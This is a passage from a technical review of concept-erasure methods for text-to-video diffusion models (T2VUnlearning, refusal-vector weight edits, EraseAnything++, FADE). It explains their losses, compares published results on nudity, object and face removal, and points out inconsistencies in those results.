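The wording of the prompt is a bigger concern. SAFREE and VideoEraser edit only tokens that look close to the concept, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that implicit prompts can still produce unsafe content. *EraseSAE* (2026) argues that training-free methods suppress a concept only superficially and that retraining the weights gives stronger guarantees. Attack results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't support this as a general rule. Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded 11.4 per cent of the time against SAFREE, far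 less often than against ESD, which retrains the weights, though somewhat more often than against MACE.

None of these methods protects a model whose weights are public, such as CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo, Open-Sora or Wan. The original network can still generate the concept, and anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave out the suppression code. Editing the weights would help only if the developer had never released the original version. Suppression during generation therefore makes sense mainly for a company that runs the model on its own servers and lets users submit only prompts.

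## Changing the weights: fine-tuning and one-step edits

A developer who plans to publish a model has to remove the concept from its weights. T2VUnlearning does this by training small additions to the network for a few hours. The low-rank refusal vector method computes a change to the existing weights from a few pairs of prompts, without any training.

### What T2VUnlearning trains the network to predict

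Ye and colleagues want the erased model to produce a clip less often the more clearly the clip shows the target concept $c$:

$$p_{\theta'}(x) \propto \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the original model's probability of generating clip $x$, $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the clip shows the concept, and $\eta$ is the erasure strength. At $\eta = 1$, erasing the concept "parachute" makes a clip with a 0.9 probability of showing a parachute less likely by a factor of 90, relative to one with a 0.01 probability.

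Taking logarithms and gradients turns this aim into the ESD target, with velocities in place of noise:

$$v_{\mathrm{neg}} = v(z_t) - \eta\,[v(z_t, c) - v(z_t)]$$

The substitution works because the velocity for a given noisy clip is a fixed multiple of the noise plus a fixed multiple of the clip. The two predictions in the formula have weights $1 + \eta$ and $-\eta$, which add up to 1, so the clip's contribution stays the same.

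Ye and colleagues set $\eta$ to 7 on CogVideoX and to 3 for nudity on HunyuanVideo. In the running example, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 7 lowers the target from 0.10 to −0.50. To reach such targets, they train a small linear adapter after each attention layer. The adapters have an inner width of 128 and change only the video tokens.

### Why short training prompts fail

ESD trains on the concept's bare name, so a network trained on "beagle dog" learns to change its prediction for those two words and the half-formed clips they produce. A detailed prompt produces different text features and different half-formed clips, and the network was not trained to change its prediction for these. This is why the beagle came back when the prompt also mentioned a grassy lawn.

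Ye and colleagues use an uncensored version of the language model Llama 3 to write detailed scene prompts that include the concept, in the format the video model expects. The original video model then generates the training examples from these prompts, so the method needs no real footage. On HunyuanVideo, nudity remained in 12.7 per cent of frames with the expanded prompts and 50.7 per cent without them.

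That comparison somewhat favours the expanded prompts, because the team wrote the test prompts using the same procedure. But the full method also worked on prompts written by people. On the sexually explicit part of SafeSora, it cut detections of exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts by over 80 per cent.

Some of the detailed prompts never name the concept. One CogVideoX test prompt describes at length a figure reclining on a bed without using "nude" or "naked".

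### Confining the update

Detailed training scenes can also teach the network to forget the lawn along with the beagle. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues locate the concept with the model's own attention. In joint attention, some of the scores between queries and keys link text tokens to video patches. Averaging the scores for the tokens of "beagle dog" gives each patch a single number, and a threshold turns these numbers into a mask $M$, with 1 where the dog is and 0 elsewhere. A penalty then discourages the adapters from changing anything outside the mask:

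$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{loc}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert o^l \odot (1 - M) \rVert^2$$

Here $o^l$ is the output of the adapter in layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Adding 0.3 to one value in a patch showing grass increases the sum by 0.09, while the same change in a patch showing the dog does not change it. The mask covers patches in every frame, so it can follow a moving dog, but the loss gives no extra weight to the frames where the concept is strongest.

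Liao and colleagues warn that a network fine-tuned to erase nudity may come to associate beaches with it and then damage beach clips that contain none. They don't measure this effect. The mask penalty should reduce the risk, although it acts only during training.

Erasing one concept can also damage related ones. Ye and colleagues choose a concept to protect, such as "person" when erasing nudity, and penalise any change in the model's prediction for it:

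$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}} = \lVert v_{\theta'}(z_t^{\mathrm{pre}}, c^{\mathrm{pre}}) - v_\theta(z_t^{\mathrm{pre}}, c^{\mathrm{pre}}) \rVert^2$$

The total loss is the erasure loss plus $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{loc}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pre}}$. On HunyuanVideo, both weights are 5. On CogVideoX, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0, so those models had no protected concept.

### What each part contributes

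The table shows the results on HunyuanVideo when Ye and colleagues removed one part at a time or changed the strength. Object class, a score from the video-generation benchmark VBench, measures whether the nudity-erased model still generates ordinary objects when prompted.

| Version | Frames with nudity | Object class |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78.08% | 88.57 |
| Full method ($\eta = 3$) | 12.73% | 87.00 |
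| Without expanded prompts | 50.69% | 86.23 |
| Without the mask penalty | 0.45% | 81.84 |
| Without the protected concept | 8.37% | 68.37 |
| Full method at $\eta = 7$ | 1.22% | 73.52 |

Protecting "person" also helps preserve ordinary objects, whose object class score falls by almost 19 points without that protection. Removing the mask penalty lowers the same score by only about five points and eliminates nearly all the remaining nudity.

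The difference matters more when counted in clips. All the nudity rates in the table are consistent with a test of 50 prompts with one 49-frame clip each, or 2,450 frames. The full method's 12.73 per cent would then be 312 frames, which must come from at least seven clips and could come from all 50. Without the mask penalty, the detector finds nudity in only 11 frames, so it finds none in at least 39 of the 50 clips.

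A developer who can't tolerate nudity should try weakening the mask penalty before raising $\eta$. In this test, dropping the penalty gave less nudity and better ordinary objects than raising $\eta$ to 7. The test covered only one concept on one backbone, and Ye and colleagues didn't try intermediate weights for the penalty.

### Results on nudity, objects and faces

T2VUnlearning left less nudity than negative prompting or SAFREE in all six of the main tests. The figures are percentages of frames.

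| Backbone and prompts | Unedited | Negative prompting | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, detailed | 57.10 | 36.00 | 32.43 | 19.73 |
| CogVideoX-5B, detailed | 61.80 | 46.35 | 35.12 | 16.47 |
| HunyuanVideo, detailed | 78.08 | 55.35 | 48.37 | 12.73 |
| CogVideoX-2B, Ring-A-Bell | 30.25 | 11.75 | 14.23 | 6.97 |
| CogVideoX-5B, Ring-A-Bell | 42.50 | 14.91 | 10.64 | 2.74 |
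| HunyuanVideo, Ring-A-Bell | 69.85 | 56.73 | 50.48 | 20.71 |

Ye and colleagues say that their method removes over 76 per cent of nudity. That is correct for the six tests pooled, but the reduction ranges from 65 per cent on CogVideoX-2B with detailed prompts to 94 per cent on CogVideoX-5B with Ring-A-Bell. On every backbone, their method's lead over the better of the two other methods is larger with detailed prompts, as we would expect if long prompts weaken methods that don't change the weights.

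The object experiments used ten versions of CogVideoX-2B, each trained to erase one class and tested with 20 prompts. The erased object was among the classifier's top five predictions in 22.9 per cent of frames, three times as often as it was the top prediction. French horns, garbage trucks and tench were never the top prediction after erasure, while churches and gas pumps still were in about 18 per cent of frames.

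Erasing garbage trucks did the most damage to other objects, with the classifier recognising the remaining nine in only 42.0 per cent of frames. These models had no protected concept, so a developer might well do better by adding one. On average, SAFREE, which does not change the weights, did just as much damage.

The face tests also suggest that protecting a concept helps preserve other faces. On HunyuanVideo, average similarity to the erased person fell from 0.41 to 0.17, while similarity to the four people meant to stay was 0.38. On CogVideoX-5B, where nothing was protected, similarity to the erased person fell from 0.39 to 0.12, but similarity to the others also dropped, to 0.25. The HunyuanVideo score slightly overstates how well other faces were preserved, because the protected face was one of the four tested. Erasure on HunyuanVideo was also weaker than average for Joe Biden, with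 similarity falling only from 0.40 to 0.30.

### How the refusal vector works

Researchers found that a single direction in a language model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) borrow this idea and look for a similar direction for an unwanted visual concept.

They start with five pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "Naked man smiling under tropical blooms" and "Man smiling under tropical blooms". They run each prompt through the network, record the activations at a chosen layer and subtract the safe activation $s_i$ from the unsafe one $u_i$. The average difference is the refusal vector:

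$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(u_i - s_i)$$

To erase the concept from an activation $x$, they subtract only the part of $x$ that lies along $r$:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \lambda\,\frac{x \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}\,r$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this removes the whole component along $r$. An activation with no such component doesn't change.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, one for nudity and one for the presence of a person. The five pairs should differ only in nudity, but their average difference is $r = (4, 3)$, which also includes some of the person coordinate. A naked person has the activation (5, 5). Its dot product with $r$ is 35, and $\lVert r \rVert^2$ is 25, so the edit subtracts 1.4 × (4, 3) = (5.6, 4.2). This leaves (−0.6, 0.8), so the edit has removed the nudity but also most of the person coordinate.

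| Activation | Before | Subtracting along (4, 3) | Subtracting along (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naked person | (5, 5) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 5) |
| Clothed person | (0, 5) | (−2.4, 3.2) | (0, 5) |

The last column shows the intended result, for which the edit must first remove the person from the refusal vector.

### Removing shared content from the vector

Facchiano and colleagues clean the vector by comparing two covariance matrices. $C_r$ describes how the five differences vary, and $C_e$ describes how activations vary over about 1,000 neutral prompts that GPT wrote. They then look for the strongest directions in

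$$C = C_r - \alpha C_e$$

Suppose the differences in the example have a variance of 4 along the nudity axis and 3 along the person axis, while the neutral prompts have variances of 0.5 and 5. With $\alpha = 1$, subtracting the neutral variances gives 3.5 and −2. Keeping only the nudity axis changes $r = (4, 3)$ to $r^* = (4, 0)$.

In general, they keep $k$ directions as the columns of a matrix $U_k$ and use $r^* = U_k U_k^\top r$. This is the contrastive low-rank factorisation. They then fold the subtraction into the weights $W$ of the next linear layer:

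$$\tilde{W} = W\left(I - \lambda\,\frac{r^* r^{*\top}}{\lVert r^* \rVert^2}\right)$$

The edit changes a row (2, 1) of $W$ to (0, 1). For the naked person, the original row gives 2 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 15. The edited row gives 0 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 5, the same value the original row gives for the clothed person. The edited matrix is the same size as the original, so generation takes no longer. The same edit applies to every frame and every denoising step.

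The published formulas have three problems for anyone implementing this from the paper. First, Facchiano and colleagues subtract the average difference before computing $C_r$, so $C_r$ measures how the pairs differ from one another, not what they share. Five identical differences would give a matrix of zeros. Second, five differences can vary in at most four directions, yet the best results came at $k = 100$, so the code presumably records many activations for each prompt. Third, they rank directions by singular value, which ignores the sign, so a direction that is very strong in the neutral prompts could rank first. Ranking by signed eigenvalue avoids this.

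The paper is also unclear about which layers it edits. The main text names layers 17 and 18, but the appendix describes edits to the text and image pathways of all 19 double blocks in Open-Sora.

### Results for the refusal vector

Facchiano and colleagues tested Open-Sora on T2VSafetyBench and ZeroScope on SafeSora, with GPT-4o judging the frames. The table gives the percentage of clips judged unsafe. The first five rows use NullSCE, which fine-tunes the model, as the comparison method, and the last five use SAFREE.

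| Content | Unedited | Comparison method | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora: copyright and trademarks | 73.0 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| Open-Sora: pornography | 44.7 | 23.0 | 13.4 |
| Open-Sora: dangerous actions | 41.8 | 22.0 | 9.1 |
| Open-Sora: gore | 74.9 | – | 5.3 |
| Open-Sora: public figures | 10.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| ZeroScope: violence | 71.7 | 50.6 | 10.2 |
| ZeroScope: terrorism | 76.0 | 52.0 | 4.0 |
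| ZeroScope: racism | 73.3 | 57.8 | 4.4 |
| ZeroScope: sexual content | 51.5 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| ZeroScope: animal abuse | 67.8 | 37.0 | 22.2 |

The average reductions that the abstract gives as 36.3 and 58.2 per cent are in percentage points. In relative terms, the method reduced unsafe clips by 74 per cent on Open-Sora and 85 per cent on ZeroScope. The reported lead of 12.9 points over NullSCE includes gore for one method but not the other. On the four categories that both cover, the lead is 11.1 points.

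Facchiano and colleagues had GPT-4o answer yes or no for each frame and combined the answers into one verdict per clip, but they don't say how. If they used a majority vote, a clip with a brief leak would count as safe.

Most of the reduction comes from subtracting the average difference. On pornography, this step alone lowered the unsafe share from 44.7 to 18.0 per cent, and the contrastive factorisation lowered it further to 13.4. These figures don't measure the factorisation's main purpose, which is to preserve people and other harmless content. The choice of neutral prompts made little difference, as five samples gave unsafe shares between 17.5 and 19.3 per cent on a subset of the prompts. Using more than five pairs brought no noticeable gain.

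The team also adapted UCE to ZeroScope by editing its text encoder. UCE removed sexual content about as well as the refusal vector did (8.9 against 9.1 per cent unsafe), but it raised the Fréchet Video Distance from 61 to 103, while the refusal vector raised it only to 64. UCE therefore damaged quality on both Wan2.1 and ZeroScope, which has an older U-Net backbone, but its removal was poor only on Wan2.1.

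### What goes wrong

Setting $\lambda$ too high visibly corrupts the video. In the two-coordinate example, doubling $\lambda$ with the cleaned vector turns (5, 5) into (−5, 5), which is as far from a clothed person as the original. Erasing several concepts can have the same effect, because Facchiano and colleagues add up the separate subtractions. If two concepts share a direction, the edit removes it twice.

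In the paper's test with five vectors at once, the share of unsafe clips in the copyright category fell from 69 to 8 per cent, but the Fréchet Video Distance on prompts about dangerous actions rose from 221 to 579. It was already 273 with one vector, so the near-constant distances in the paper's main results don't hold on every set of prompts.

Li and colleagues list blur among the refusal vector's faults. They measured its side effects on Wan2.1 with prompts unrelated to the erased concepts. VBench's imaging quality fell from 67.2 to 62.8, and motion smoothness fell from 98.5 to 93.3. The Fréchet Video Distance rose from 147 to 185 with the refusal vector and to 216 with T2VUnlearning. Li and colleagues developed a rival method, and they erased many concepts at once, which neither the refusal vector nor T2VUnlearning was mainly designed to do. Chen and Feng describe ConceptVoid as an extension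 of T2VUnlearning to several concepts.

T2VUnlearning can also reduce picture quality when it erases only one concept. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports that the method lowered CogVideoX-2B's imaging quality from 0.55 to 0.39, while negative prompting lowered it only to 0.51. Damage to the depiction of people is harder to quantify. Ye and colleagues' score for ordinary objects doesn't measure whether a nudity-erased model still draws the person in the original prompt, and Facchiano and colleagues don't count people either.

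### Choosing a method before releasing weights

| | T2VUnlearning | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|
| Data | expanded prompts, clips from the model itself, optionally a concept to protect | five prompt pairs and about 1,000 neutral prompts |
| Computing time for one concept | 2 hours on a V100 for CogVideoX-2B or HunyuanVideo, 4 for CogVideoX-5B | 0.4 GPU-hours |
| What changes | new adapters after the attention layers | existing feed-forward weights |
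| Original tests | CogVideoX, HunyuanVideo | Open-Sora, ZeroScope |

Facchiano and colleagues compare their method's 0.4 GPU-hours with about 1,000 for fine-tuning Open-Sora on 25,000 labelled clips. T2VUnlearning is a more relevant comparison because it needs no labelled clips, and it takes a few hours. The 0.4 GPU-hour estimate assumes ten forward passes, one for each prompt in the five pairs, and leaves out the neutral prompts, which a developer can reuse for other concepts.

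The form of the edit matters more for a public release, because anyone who downloads T2VUnlearning's adapters as separate modules can delete them. The adapters are linear, so a developer could try to multiply them into the preceding attention weights. This is difficult where text and video tokens share those weights, because the adapters change only video tokens. Ye and colleagues don't discuss merging the adapters into the weights.

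The refusal vector edit changes the weights directly, so there is no separate component to delete. At $\lambda = 1$, the edited layer outputs zero for any input along $r^*$, so nobody can recover the lost part of $W$ from that layer alone. Facchiano and colleagues call such changes irreversible, but someone could still retrain the model to produce the concept. Neither team tested whether retraining would restore it.

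They also tested the edit against attack prompts. They took 100 pornography prompts on which it had left no unsafe frames, optimised the wording to defeat it and got unsafe content in only 4 per cent of frames. This was an easy test because the edit had already worked perfectly on those prompts. On Wan2.1, Li and colleagues found that prompts from the same attack succeeded 38.7 per cent of the time against the refusal vector, compared with 52.2 per cent against the unedited model.

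If a developer is about to release a new model and can keep the unedited version private, it is sensible to try the refusal vector first to erase one broad concept, because it takes less than an hour and doesn't change the model's size. If detailed prompts still bring the concept back, the developer can fine-tune with expanded prompts and a protected concept, and should merge the adapters and test the merged model before publishing it. Tests of either method should include clothed people and ordinary movement, since the damage may not show up in a nudity score.

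## Training the model to keep the concept out of every frame

EraseAnything++ and FADE each have a component aimed at concepts that return partway through a clip, which T2VUnlearning and the refusal vector lack. EraseAnything++, which Fan and colleagues designed for Open-Sora 2.0, trains the model to remove the concept from the first frame and then from the whole clip. Li and colleagues developed FADE mainly on Wan2.1. It gives extra weight during training to the frames with the largest errors, and it can erase many concepts from one model.

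### How EraseAnything++ trains on frames

EraseAnything++ trains low-rank adapters on the matrices that turn text tokens into queries and keys. Its erasure loss has two parts. One is the ESD target for velocities, with a strength of $\eta = 2$. In the running example, this gives a target of 0.20 − 2 × 0.10 = 0. The other part penalises the attention that video patches pay to the concept's words. If $a_f$ is the total attention to those words in frame $f$, the penalty over the clip is

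$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attn}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} a_f$$

Fan and colleagues shuffle the words of the training prompts so that the adapter can't simply learn to ignore one position in the sentence.

The method applies these losses to the first frame, called the anchor, and then to all frames. The all-frame stage weights every frame equally, so a brief spike in $a_f$ adds little to the penalty. In a clip of 33 latent frames with $a_f = 0.1$ throughout, the penalty is 0.1. If $a_f$ rises to 0.9 in one frame, the penalty rises only to 0.124.

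A separate preservation loss keeps the model's predictions unchanged for other concepts, which GPT-4o selects. It also includes a contrastive term that should make the network treat "nude" less like its synonym "naked" and more like unrelated words. The published formula for this term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rsc}} = \log \frac{\sum_i \exp(F^e \cdot F^{k_i}/\tau)}{\exp(F^e \cdot F^{\mathrm{syn}}/\tau)}$$

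Here $F^e$, $F^{\mathrm{syn}}$ and $F^{k_i}$ are attention features for the target, its synonym and the unrelated words. Minimising this formula would have the opposite of the intended effect, because the loss falls as the target's features move closer to those of its synonym. Anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to reverse the sign.

### Limiting the damage to other concepts

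Erasure and preservation often pull the weights in different directions. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_p$ the gradient of the preservation loss. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the weights by $-\alpha d$. Fan and colleagues choose the direction $d$ closest to $g_e$ that satisfies $g_p \cdot d \ge -\varepsilon$, which limits the rise in the preservation loss to about $\alpha\varepsilon$ per step. The solution is

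$$d = g_e + \lambda g_p, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{-g_p \cdot g_e - \varepsilon}{\lVert g_p \rVert^2}\right)$$

Suppose $g_e = (4, -3)$ and $g_p = (0, 2)$. Their dot product is −6, so following $g_e$ would harm other concepts. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 2$, the formula gives $\lambda = (6 - 2)/4 = 1$ and $d = (4, -1)$. The table shows the effect of one step with $\alpha = 0.01$.

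| Rule | Direction | Fall in erasure loss | Rise in preservation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure gradient alone | (4, −3) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Tolerance of 2 | (4, −1) | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Tolerance of 0 | (4, 0) | 0.16 | 0 |

Some tolerance is necessary because the two gradients can point in exactly opposite directions. If $g_e$ were (0, −3), a tolerance of 0 would give $d = (0, 0)$ and training would stop.

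Computing both gradients separately would be slow, so Fan and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ as they train, raising it when the preservation loss rises faster than the tolerance allows and lowering it otherwise. With their settings ($\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.001$), the permitted rise per step is only 0.00005. They train on one example at a time, and the loss could easily differ by more than that between two examples. The method therefore needs to compare the loss before and after each step on the same example with the same noise, which their algorithm does not specify.

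### Results on Open-Sora

The first two columns of results below give the percentage of frames with nudity in 129-frame clips, and the last gives VBench's object class score.

| Method | Detailed prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Object class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Open-Sora | 58.56 | 28.63 | 90.52 |
| SAFREE | 32.12 | 13.17 | 48.48 |
| Negative prompting | 36.00 | 11.75 | 91.94 |
| VideoEraser | 21.45 | 10.13 | 80.62 |
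| T2VUnlearning | 19.73 | 6.97 | 87.00 |
| EraseAnything++ | 17.29 | 8.04 | 89.43 |

EraseAnything++ removes about 70 per cent of the nudity on both prompt sets, with little loss of ordinary objects. But some of the comparison figures seem to come from a different backbone, because the nudity rates for T2VUnlearning and negative prompting match, to two decimal places, those Ye and colleagues published for CogVideoX-2B.

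The three object-erasure figures that Fan and colleagues report for Open-Sora are also identical to published results for CogVideoX-2B. The classifier recognises the requested object in 78.38 per cent of frames from the unedited model. After erasure with T2VUnlearning, it recognises the target in 7.62 per cent of frames and the other objects in 54.03 per cent. Two different models would not produce so many identical results by chance, so Fan and colleagues most likely reused the CogVideoX-2B figures.

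These tables therefore can't show that EraseAnything++ beats T2VUnlearning on Open-Sora. EraseAnything++ left the erased object in 5.85 per cent of frames and preserved other objects in 76.45 per cent, but there is no reliable Open-Sora baseline to compare these figures with. VideoEraser's nudity figures don't have this problem, and EraseAnything++ improves on them by two to four percentage points.

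Fan and colleagues devised the Concept Drift Rate, so they can't have taken those results from earlier papers. EraseAnything++ has the lowest drift rate in all four tests, but its lead over T2VUnlearning is small, with rates of 7.18 and 7.86 per cent respectively on detailed nudity prompts. Ye and colleagues' detailed prompt set contains 100 prompts for CogVideoX and 50 for HunyuanVideo. Fan and colleagues don't say how many clips they generated, but with 200, the difference would be about one clip.

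Fan and colleagues' results also indicate how long an erased concept stays after it returns. Across the four tests, the detector found the concept in an average of 13.0 per cent of EraseAnything++'s frames. About 9.4 per cent of clips showed it in the opening, and another 4.9 per cent showed it only later. Even if the concept filled every frame of the first group, the second group would have to supply the other 3.6 percentage points, which means showing the concept in roughly 70 per cent of its frames or more, on average. The calculation is approximate because the researchers publish only an average share of clean openings, but it suggests that most returns are long enough for a tester to catch by sampling frames.

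### Late targets and the tolerance setting

The drift rate for nudity is somewhat higher when the unedited model's clip introduces the target after the first frame (9.01 against 6.32 per cent). For objects, the rates are 8.59 and 6.18 per cent. The first-frame anchor is therefore not essential for suppressing a concept that the prompt introduces later.

The share of frames with nudity is lower for late targets, at 15.70 against 18.04 per cent. But late targets have fewer frames in which to appear, so the lower share doesn't mean that the method erases them better.

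The tolerance controls how much damage the training accepts. Dynamic degree is VBench's measure of how many clips contain real movement.

| Tolerance | Drift rate | Frames with nudity | Dynamic degree | Object class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.4% | 24.9% | 57.0 | 90.2 |
| 0.02 | 8.7% | 20.1% | 56.6 | 89.9 |
| 0.05 (default) | 7.2% | 17.3% | 55.8 | 89.4 |
| 0.10 | 6.9% | 15.9% | 53.1 | 87.7 |
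| 0.20 | 7.5% | 14.3% | 48.7 | 84.3 |

With no tolerance, EraseAnything++ leaves more nudity than VideoEraser. The default tolerance is a reasonable compromise, because doubling it lowers nudity by only about another 1.4 points and reduces dynamic degree by 2.7 points. At 0.20, nudity keeps falling but the drift rate rises, possibly because more clips start clean and so enter the drift calculation. Fan and colleagues don't report the share of clips that start clean at each tolerance, so readers can't check this explanation.

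### FADE's closed-form edit

FADE begins with UCE's formula, which Li and colleagues apply to all the target concepts together. For each concept they use the average of its bare name and four motion phrases from GPT-4:

$$\bar{c} = \tfrac{1}{5}(c + m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4)$$

In the earlier example, an edit based on the word "parachute" gave 60 per cent of the intended shift to a phrase whose cosine similarity to it was 0.6. Suppose the five vectors each have length 1 and every pair has a similarity of 0.6. Then $\bar{c} \cdot m_1$ and $\lVert \bar{c} \rVert^2$ are both 0.68, so if the regularisation constant is small, each of the five gets almost the full shift. A new phrase with a similarity of 0.6 to all of them gets 0.6/0.68, or 88 per cent, of it.

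Averaging also makes the edit less precise. A word for a different concept, with a similarity of 0.2 to each of the five, would get 29 per cent of the shift instead of 20.

The edit is at full strength during the early, noisy denoising steps and fades to a fifth of that by the end, because Li and colleagues found that a constant edit over-sharpened textures. The same schedule applies to every frame. The edit alone leaves the targets largely visible.

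The paper's settings for object erasure also appear contradictory. They list the "held-out nine Imagenette classes" as the phrases to protect, but the main model erases all ten classes. With that list, the formula would try to erase and preserve the same objects. The description makes sense only for a model that erases one class.

### Adapters that vary over the clip

Li and colleagues train a separate adapter for each concept to remove what remains. They attach it to a feed-forward layer in each of the 30 blocks. For an input $x$, it adds

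$$B_0D_0x + B_1\big(\phi(f,t) \odot D_1x\big)$$

The first term works the same way in every frame. In the second, a tiny network $\phi$ takes the frame's position and the denoising step and returns two numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the correction.

The main training loss is the one used in ESD, with the edited model as the teacher. Li and colleagues also measure the squared error $\delta_f$ between the prediction and the target in each of five latent frames, and add half the average of the three largest errors to the main loss.

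| Errors in the five frames | Average | Average of the worst three | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The two clips have the same average error, but the uneven one has the higher loss because each of a clip's three worst frames counts 1.8 times as much as each of the other two. The error measures distance from the training target, not whether the concept is visible, so a frame could also rank among the worst because it is hard to predict.

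In pilot runs, Li and colleagues found that using all five frames did not close the reactivation gap and that using only the worst frame made training unstable. They give no figures for these runs, and the published ablation never removes this loss, so its effect on leakage is unmeasured.

Another loss discourages flicker by penalising the squared change in $\phi$ from one latent frame to the next. A jump from 0.3 to 0.9 adds 0.36 to this loss, while two steps of 0.3 add 0.18 in total. The remaining loss keeps the adapter's predictions close to the edited model's on neutral prompts and on prompts for all the other erased concepts. The parachute adapter, for example, is trained to stay close to the edited model's predictions on church prompts.

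Li and colleagues express each frame's position as a fraction of the clip, so they can train on five latent frames and generate 21. Neighbouring frames in training are a quarter of the clip apart, which in an 81-frame clip is five latent frames, or about 1.25 seconds. The adapter can learn to suppress a concept more strongly over a second or so, but it had no training examples for correcting a quarter-second burst. The low gap of 2.7 points in FADE's 81-frame clips suggests that stretching the positions from five latent frames to 21 works.

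### Choosing adapters for each prompt

FADE uses a router to decide which adapters to switch on. It compares every token in the prompt with every token in the concept's name and takes the highest cosine similarity, $s$. The adapter's strength is

$$g = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{s - \tau}{T}\right)$$

For "church", Li and colleagues set $\tau = 0.336$ and $T = 0.020$. A similarity of 0.36 gives an adapter strength of 0.77, and 0.30 gives 0.14. At 0.27 the strength is 0.04, below the 0.05 cutoff, so the adapter stays off. If a prompt names several erased concepts, FADE adds their adapters together.

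Matching single tokens causes some false alarms. For example, "an English garden" can switch on the adapter for the English springer. Li and colleagues accept a few such errors. Misses matter more, because if a prompt describes a church without using a similar word, the adapter may stay off and only the weak closed-form edit remains.

FADE resisted existing attacks better than the alternatives. With FADE, Ring-A-Bell prompts produced nudity 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for VideoEraser and 93.3 per cent for the unedited model. P4D succeeded 32.1 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues did not test attacks designed to keep the router from recognising a concept.

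### Sixteen concepts in one model

The main FADE model erases ten objects, five painters' styles and nudity from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. The router disables the adapter for the tench, which Wan2.1 can't draw, so 15 adapters remain active. The average object score falls from 77.8 to 4.9, compared with 15.5 for VideoEraser, the best of the other methods. Human raters who didn't know which method had made each clip gave nearly the same scores, 5 for FADE and 15 for VideoEraser on a 100-point scale.

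FADE lowers the average similarity to the erased painters' work from 90.6 to 35.4. In a separate model that erases 30 celebrities, recognition of them falls from 88.6 to 6.4 per cent, while recognition of ten other celebrities drops only from 90.8 to 86.1. On prompts that name two erased objects, FADE's average score for each object is 4.0, against 12.9 for VideoEraser.

Li and colleagues also tested three other backbones. The object scores below average five classes.

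| Backbone | Unedited | VideoEraser | FADE | Rise in FVD with FADE | Frames with nudity, unedited → FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1, 1.3B | 84.8 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 7.8% | 84% → 19% |
| Wan2.1, 14B | 90.3 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 13.6% | 86% → 15% |
| CogVideoX-2B | 81.5 | 18.3 | 6.3 | 8.4% | 79% → 22% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 72.6 | 15.3 | 9.2 | 17.2% | not reported |

FADE edits key and value matrices that text and video tokens share in CogVideoX-2B, yet it does little damage, so the sharing evidently doesn't rule out this kind of edit.

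The nudity figures are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues say they generated five clips for each of the 4,703 prompts in I2P, a set that tends to produce inappropriate images. But when Fan and colleagues ran the same prompts on the image generator Flux, NudeNet found only 605 body parts, so at most 13 per cent of the images could contain one. It seems unlikely that unedited Wan2.1 would show nudity in 84 per cent of frames on these prompts. Generating all 23,515 clips would also take about 99 days per method on one graphics card at FADE's published speed. Li and colleagues may have used only the sexual prompts, or counted labels that other researchers leave out.

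In a test of how erasure changes with the number of concepts, the ten-object model has an average score of 4.9 and a Fréchet Video Distance of 158.8, the same as the 16-concept model. Adding six concepts changes the closed-form edit, so the figures should differ slightly. The main object result may come from the ten-object model.

The margin over image methods also warrants some caution. Ports of ESD to Wan2.1 left most of the objects in place, but *FOMO* (Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how erasure changes the surrounding scene, found that ESD reduced unsafe content on HunyuanVideo from 53.1 to 1.8 per cent. ESD also changed the scene more than any other method tested. The test erased only nudity, but it shows that ESD's loss can remove a concept from a video transformer, though much of the difficulty is in preserving everything else.

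### Does the frame-aware part reduce leakage?

Li and colleagues don't report reactivation gaps or peak scores in their main comparison or their appendix, so it is unknown whether FADE has a smaller gap than VideoEraser.

The averages allow a comparison of peaks because a clip's highest score can't be lower than its average. VideoEraser's mean peak must therefore be at least 15.5, while FADE's is 7.6, so FADE's worst frames are cleaner on average. Removing frame-by-frame control raises FADE's mean peak to 12.7, so the control helps, but FADE beats VideoEraser on this measure without it.

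It is also unclear whether the improvement comes from the frame's position. Li and colleagues tested the small network with only one of its two inputs.

| What the adapter's strength depends on | Average object score | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Frame position and denoising step | 4.9 | 158.8 |
| Denoising step only | 6.1 | 204.2 |
| Frame position only | 7.5 | 220.3 |
| Neither | 4.2 | 182.6 |

Using either input alone gives worse results than using neither. Li and colleagues conclude that both inputs are needed, but they don't report the gap for the two single-input versions. Those gaps would show whether adjusting the correction over the clip reduces leakage or whether most of the benefit comes from adjusting it over the denoising steps.

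### Separate adapters or one shared adapter

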